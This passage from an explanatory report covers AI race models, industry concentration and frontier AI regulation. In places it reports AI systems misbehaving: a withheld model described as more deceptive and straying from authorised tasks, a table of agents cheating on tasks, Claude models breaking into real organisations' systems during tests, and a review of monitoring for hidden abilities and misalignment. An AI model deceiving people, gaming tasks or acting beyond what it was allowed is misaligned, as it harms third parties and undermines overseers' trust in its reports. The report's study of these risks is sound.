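Every team would be better off if all of them were completely safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff, which at maximum enmity is the average safety level divided by the number of teams. With two teams, each expects 0.25 when they race and 0.5 when both are completely safe. With five teams, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2.

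### What happens when teams know their capabilities

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford more precautions, and weak ones gamble.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when s is Δ/e, so the leader can take that much care without tempting the runner-up to gamble.

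The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas.

| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| μ = 4, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, except when each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a lot and enmity is moderate. Under those conditions only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Danger always falls when skill matters more or enmity is lower.

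Knowing about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, and teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. For example, with two teams, the importance of skill (μ) at 0.4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 percent when all capabilities are public and 82 percent when each team knows only its own.

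In this highly simplified model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, only one AI ever matters, and the highest score always wins. Later models change these assumptions, and some of the conclusions change as a result.

### Are two rivals safer than ten?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer slows down only if a month's delay removes enough risk, and the amount it demands is

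N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A developer bears only part of the danger its speed adds for everyone, which multiplies r by N. Each extra rival is also one more company to take customers from.

| Developers | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
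|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under one common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the differences between the rows mean much. The table also assumes that when there are fewer developers, the remaining ones don't get the others' compute. After a merger, though, the combined company would have both companies' chips. In Gan's model, doubling the compute used for research makes research about 40 percent faster, so a merger would reduce the danger by less than the table suggests.

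Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and also find that developers put more into speed and less into safety when there are more of them. Past a certain number of developers, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and build it anyway.

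Polborn alone had earlier reached a different result. In the model that Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. A catastrophe happens if the loosest choice passes some unknown limit, and it costs everyone 1. Winning is worth π. (This π is the value of the prize to the player keenest to win, not a share of industry value as in Gan's formula.) That player's temptation to go further than the others is proportional to

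(N − 1) × π / (N × (N + π)).

With π at 0.5, this comes to 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten, so the worst number of players is two. If the player who most wants to win considers winning twice as good as a catastrophe is bad, the worst number is three.

The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes harm. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, so a team with many rivals can expect its own carelessness to do less harm. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than everyone else always raises the risk, but it gains less of an advantage when there are more players. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the AI industry, where several companies release powerful systems and any of them could cause an accident.

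However, Polborn's comparison holds the keenest player fixed, and that player alone determines how reckless everyone is. Adding developers also makes it more likely that one of them is careless. If each has a 10 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome. The added risk probably outweighs the benefit Polborn found, since the temptation fell by a little over half between two players and ten, while the chance of a careless one more than tripled in this example.

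Having fewer developers also leaves each one richer, and economists disagree about whether that improves safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that monopoly profits could pay for faster progress towards dangerous models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more money per developer always speeds up progress, but can also improve safety when there are few developers, because they can afford both. They suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

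### Number or closeness?

Some people who worry about racing care more about how close developers are to each other than about how many there are. Armstrong and colleagues' model strongly supports this view when capabilities are public. A team that leads by 0.5 chooses the same level of safety whether it has one rival or twenty. The number of teams matters only because having more teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so with μ at 1 it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

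Gan's results show that the value of a lead can matter as much as the number of rivals. Removing one of three developers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Keeping all three but making a head start half as useful lowers it to 49 percent. Being level with rivals is dangerous only if someone can pull ahead. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases would have a much weaker effect because they come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals.

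Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study how decisive a small lead is. In their two-country version of the race, the chance that country 1 wins is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k is a country's capability minus its safety, m measures how decisive a lead is, and the e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.5, country 1 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When the countries learn each other's capabilities, they either find that they are far apart and compete less or find that they are close and cut safety sharply. On balance, this public knowledge makes the race safer unless small leads are very decisive.

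A big lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between states in which the follower can release a risky version of the technology before fully understanding it. If the two sides are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower takes that risk to try to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, it doesn't take that risk, and the shared risk is higher when the race is close. So a gap that may be safe between two friendly companies can be dangerous between rival governments.

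An experiment with people also suggests that falling behind makes them take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

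In the planned tests, players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe nearly doubled after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this was borderline and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Each game had only two players, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals would make people more reckless.

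*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI language models on a version of this game in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but miscalculated the payoffs, so this is weak evidence about companies.

How much care developers take seems to depend more on the gap between them and the reward for being ahead than on how many there are, though a hostile follower can reverse the effect of the gap. The leading AI companies are so close together that the industry most resembles a race in which a small lead is valuable but no company has a safe one.

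### What developers can see of each other

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so knowing whether a rival has slowed down can make a race safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, they slow down without an agreement, because a disaster would end both their profits. In between, either outcome is possible. When they slow down, a company with a lead may stop and wait for safety research or its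 rival to catch up. Slowing down is harder to sustain if companies can hide their best models for a while, because a company that starts racing again can build a bigger lead before the other notices. The gap between internal and public models, which already makes forecasting difficult, could therefore also make companies less careful.

In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two companies always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They may never stop, making disaster certain, if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped or thinks the other is likely to be reckless. Faster information mostly helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can temporarily hurt, because each company waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

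Companies also learn from their rivals' releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If the first to release wins many more customers, both may release too early, especially when their systems are similar enough that both are likely to be safe or both unsafe. But if testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal the problems. Competition can then make the companies too cautious, even judged only by their combined profits.

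### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards that its most capable models need. It lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

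This is close to Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player sets the level for everyone. The last promise limits the decline. If two developers followed the same rule, the less careful one would have no reason to loosen further, because its rival would still have stronger safeguards. But one careless developer could pull everyone else's requirements down to just above its own. A rule like this works better when few developers can release a high-risk system, and worse when those a few months behind the frontier can do so too.

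Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. In 2023 the company promised not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures were ready. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise, and that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, according to Time, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. AI Impacts made the same argument about the cautious company with a clear lead. Since the leaders keep overtaking each other, Anthropic is unlikely to stay in the lead for long.

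These changes are some evidence that close competition weakens caution. Anthropic made its promise when OpenAI had a clear lead and dropped it when three companies were close together. But companies also have commercial reasons to drop expensive promises, and blaming competitors looks better than blaming investors. By contrast, OpenAI had earlier committed to cooperate with a rival in some circumstances. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves OpenAI to judge when another project qualifies.

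### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

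This is a counterexample to the simplest race models, since OpenAI accepted a delay while Anthropic and Google were close competitors. But OpenAI probably lost little by waiting, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a deceptive model that ignores its instructions would have been a bad product. A harder case would be a model that customers liked but that put other people at risk, just after a rival had taken the lead. OpenAI also chose the standard and ran the tests itself, so outsiders can't tell how often companies release models with similar problems.

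### Can rivals make each other more careful?

Competition can also reward safety. A company known for unreliable models may lose customers, and outsiders can judge one company's models by comparing them with another's. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for alignment problems, which requires at least two companies.

Such comparisons became easier in December 2026, when the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes its safety test results. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

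| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic's result of 4.1 percent is better than xAI's and worse than OpenAI's. Without rivals, a buyer would have little basis for judging it. These developers all work in the same industry at the same time, so the number of competitors can't explain why their results differ so much. Differences between companies don't fully explain it either, because Google's two models are 55 percentage points apart, more than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's.

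The figures measure how models behave in one set of tests, and a developer could lower its score by training for similar tests without making its models safer in general. They also don't show whether customers react. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that how a company makes money can affect how much safety its customers demand (CNAS, 2026). A bank that lets AI agents move money would probably pay a lot for one that rarely cheats, while someone who uses a free chatbot for fun may not care.

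Customers mostly punish the faults that hurt them. A model that helps a stranger build a weapon may still serve its paying customers well, giving them no reason to leave. Zhang and colleagues found that customers on OpenRouter also put a very high value on capability. A developer whose precautions make its model noticeably less capable would therefore lose many customers, unless its rivals took the same precautions or a regulator required them.

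## Is a small number of large AI developers easier to regulate?

Regulators can more easily find, question and pressure large developers when there are only a few. Concentration helps much less with checking the developers' claims, because regulators and outside reviewers still depend on information the companies choose to share. Rules aimed at the largest developers also do little about the open-weight and foreign models a few months behind them.

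### Why a short list helps

The main alternative to regulating developers is to regulate everyone who uses AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions affecting jobs, loans or health care. A shop that advertised a job on social media could plausibly have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. In contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies building frontier systems.

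When there are only a few large developers, a small group of experts can cover the whole industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how AI agents might go wrong inside four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in a single pilot exercise. A regulator with few companies to watch can also judge each one's case individually. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes that Britain set up a regulator of this kind, which would state broad principles instead of detailed rules and require each developer to show how it met them.

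Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms already write safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It argues for eight claims to show that the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) is low, such as that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Someone has to read the evidence for every claim, which is feasible for five developers but probably not for five hundred.

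Large companies can also pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $100 billion. Halving that chance would be worth $500 million a year to society. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so halving the chance is worth only $25 million a year to it. A developer worth more than $100 billion would have reason to spend up to $500 million a year, if courts made it pay for the damage.

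*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Because the insurer would have money at stake, it would inspect them and charge careless ones more. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires the cover. A pool of four or five members also spreads risk poorly, since one very large accident could bankrupt all of them.

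### What the current laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all put their heaviest duties on the largest developers or models. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates |
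| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on risks from internal use | Similar, with a new state office to oversee them | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
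| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. At that rate, California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be nearly $2 billion. New York's new office will be part of its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience overseeing a limited number of large firms.

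The two state laws mainly require developers to write down their precautions and follow them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects that no law requires those precautions to be adequate. It also reports that, within two years, all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. A developer that weakens its framework and publishes the change may still be complying with the law. The EU goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks.

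Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a developer using a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about two years after the leader. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The EU also defines the abilities it worries about by comparison with the most advanced models, so that part of its definition changes as those models improve.

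Developers also have some freedom in how they count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that companies can exploit vague accounting rules to stay below a threshold. Badly designed rules can also discourage safety work. For example, if compute spent on making a model safer counts towards the threshold, a developer close to it has a reason to do less of that work.

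### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to companies rather than models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They don't insist on that figure, and they leave open whether the rules should be light or strict.

One of their reasons is that it has become hard to say how much compute went into a model. They ask whether the count should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a training run that failed and had to be restarted. If a model keeps learning after its release, perhaps all the compute that runs it should count. They also reject a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous abilities, because it would reward developers for not testing for those abilities.

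Rules for individual models would miss some dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a developer's training methods, or an employee could sabotage its internal systems. A company could combine a highly capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot about them.

Under company-based rules, a developer could report regularly on any new abilities or dangerous behaviour in its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Banking regulation also focuses on the company, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole bank operates. American drug regulation covers individual products because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

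A company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would spot this easily, since so few firms can claim to be at the frontier. American courts and bank regulators also have long experience treating related companies as one.

They accept that company-based rules would cover too little if models well behind the frontier became dangerous, and they have no good answer to this. Their approach therefore depends on the most dangerous abilities staying with the few companies that spend the most, at least long enough for regulators to act.

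SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based regulation, because its coverage depends partly on a model's training compute but many of its duties concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixed laws a sensible intermediate step.

### Chips as a regulatory handle

Regulators can also regulate the chips that developers need. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms.

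- Authorities can detect large-scale AI computing, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy once it is public.
- Chips are easy to count, and their speed is known.
- Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with this control. It could learn who can train large models, for example by keeping a register of advanced chips. It could direct chips towards some uses or developers and away from others. It could also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a very large training run before the chips will carry it out. They warn that careless versions of these policies could invade privacy or concentrate power further, and they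 suggest excluding small-scale computing from them.

Control over chips depends on there being few companies in the chip supply chain, however many AI developers there are. One company makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines and another sells most AI processors, so a government could use chip controls as effectively on fifty developers as on three. This weakens the case for tolerating concentration among developers to keep them governable.

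A sole supplier doesn't guarantee control, though. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he said he had not known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his earlier assurance that he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed. Nvidia's sales records show a chip's first buyer but not necessarily where the chip is now. Developers can also avoid American suppliers, as Meituan did when it trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

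### What METR could and could not establish

The most useful evidence on oversight comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review of the misalignment section. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

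METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

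It is encouraging that a small outside team found specific weaknesses in a company's safety argument and published them, which the Federal Communications Commission rarely managed in decades of regulating Bell. But the reassuring conclusion rested mostly on the models' limited abilities, which is worrying because those abilities were growing fast. A review that relies on a model being too weak to be dangerous has to be repeated for the next model.

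METR had more access and reached a sharper result when it reviewed another section of the risk report. The review was part of its longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Even with this access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

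Sometimes a company doesn't know about an incident it should disclose. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, and that staff noticed the gap only while collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

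Under a law requiring companies to report incidents, the fourth would have gone unreported until someone looked again. Outside scrutiny helped even before METR read the records, because preparing for it made Anthropic check its work. But Anthropic's own staff found the incident, and a less forthcoming company might not have disclosed it.

### Lobbying and capture

A few large companies can organise to influence the government more easily than many small ones, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. When a rule affects four companies, each gains enough from changing it to pay for lobbying. Members of the public each lose only a little from a weak rule, so few fight it.

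AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic took in that much in less than three hours at its August rate of revenue, so the companies could spend far more if they thought it would work.

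So far, the AI industry's political spending has not achieved what the industry wanted. Transformer's November 2026 analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's congressional elections, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Disagreement among the companies contributed to this result, since Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president funded the other. A merger between leading developers could end that disagreement, a disadvantage of concentration that market-share figures don't measure.

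Companies that support regulation also try to shape it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring outside testing of large models for four kinds of danger and letting the government block unsafe releases, and says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its legislative proposal. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger in some ways than an existing bill in Congress and weaker in others, but he was not sure it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei replied to critics that the company could have handled the draft better, but he defended its record, including its support for SB 53 when that was politically risky.

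Officials are also considering an industry body that would write and enforce its own rules under a federal agency's supervision. The American securities industry works partly this way. As Lawfare describes it, all frontier developers would have to obey the rules, and a company that objected could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The body could hire experts that a government agency struggles to attract. But the companies might capture it, and that risk would be greater with only three or four leading companies, because each would have a large say in the rules. Independent members could reduce the risk, but many people who know enough to serve have worked for the companies.

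Governments may also need the companies they regulate. In Bell's case, the Defense Department opposed the breakup because it relied on the network. A similar problem arose in AI in early 2026, in a dispute over limits that Anthropic placed on military uses of Claude. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the Defense Department got six months to phase them out. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the department. The government could break with Anthropic because it had another supplier. If there had been only one developer, the government would have had to accept the limits or do without its models.

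Regulation can also increase concentration. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million. Revenue and spending thresholds protect small developers from these costs, but they would give a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there. A licensing system could do more harm to newcomers if approval takes months, because a frontier model loses half its market share in about twelve weeks.

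### Who can block a release?

The federal government already blocks some releases without a specific law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported in 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly holding back frontier models without specifying its criteria. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Such informal pressure is possible partly because there are so few developers. But an administration that doesn't publish its criteria can favour its friends, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was blocked because it is dangerous or because the administration dislikes its developer. Amodei proposes limiting the blocking power to the four dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism.

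Congress has three main proposals for putting this power into law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
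| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards for internal use as well as release; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most information. Its evaluators would see models before a company used them internally, which rules that apply only at release cannot achieve. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If the regulator limited how fast capabilities could grow, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

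An earlier FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with bipartisan support, tied its requirements to a developer's size and would have replaced state rules with national ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the bill's Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin, saying it focused on only a "handful of companies". Trahan's revised version has no Republican sponsor so far, while the SAFE AI Act has one, Maloy.

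None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Transformer thought the election had made strong legislation much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

Timing may be a bigger problem than politics. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time, from about a week of human work to more than half a year. Officials writing detailed rules would have to guess what kind of system the rules would cover.

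### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without waiting for Congress because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

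Unlike METR, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions. It can also use developers' published promises against them, since a company that advertises precautions it doesn't take may be deceiving customers. This strengthens laws like SB 53 somewhat, but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Consumer protection law is still poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it mostly concerns harm to customers, and a dangerous model may mainly hurt people who aren't customers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation, so it negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. The inquiries had not produced any published findings by early December.

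### Open-weight and foreign developers

The state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, could also cover a Chinese developer that trained a large enough model and had enough revenue. Xiaomi and Meituan easily pass the revenue test because of their other businesses, but a specialist such as Moonshot might not. California could find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States.

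The EU has more influence over foreign companies because they want to sell to its customers. Its rules apply to anyone who offers a model on the European market, and developers of the largest models must appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork but not from the duties for the largest models. A developer that doesn't care about European sales can ignore these rules, and people in Europe could still download its models from elsewhere.

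Open-weight models also make it harder to stop a system already in use. If OpenAI finds a serious danger in a model it runs on its own servers, it can withdraw the model in minutes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove its safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to act before publication, when a foreign developer has little reason to give it access to the model.

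Cybersecurity shows how little time governments gain from having only a few American developers to regulate. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, came out in November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one could match that ability between March and June 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028.

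Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread this way, strict limits on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They favour investing heavily in protecting hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Defenders would probably use frontier models, and would have a few months' head start if the leading developers gave them access to new models first.

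Rules for the leading developers can still affect the followers indirectly. Amodei's proposal would require developers to protect their models from theft, which matters because a thief who copied a frontier model would have no lag. Companies could also be stricter about who can use their models' outputs to train competitors. This kind of training, called distillation, probably closes only part of the gap between Chinese and American developers, so stricter limits would slow the followers without stopping them.

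## Can the leading AI developers agree among themselves to slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said publicly, within nine hours of each other, that the industry should slow down. It probably helped that there were only four of them. But they didn't say how much slower they would go, and the accord they signed later that month doesn't limit how fast models may improve. An agreement with real limits would be hard to keep, because each company could gain by cheating. It might also be illegal in the United States, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

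### When rivals can keep an agreement

Economists usually study agreements between rivals by modeling firms that promise each other to keep prices high. An agreement to slow down works in much the same way. Each developer gives up customers it could win with a better AI model, and its rivals do the same.

Suppose n equal firms earn a total profit of 1 in each period while they all keep the agreement, so each gets 1/n. A firm that cheats takes every customer and earns the whole 1 for one period. The others then abandon the agreement for good, and competition leaves nobody with any profit. Let δ be what a firm thinks $1 in the next period is worth today, so that δ = 0.9 means 90 cents. Cheating is worth 1 in total. Keeping the agreement is worth

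1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1 / (n × (1 − δ)),

which is at least 1 only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

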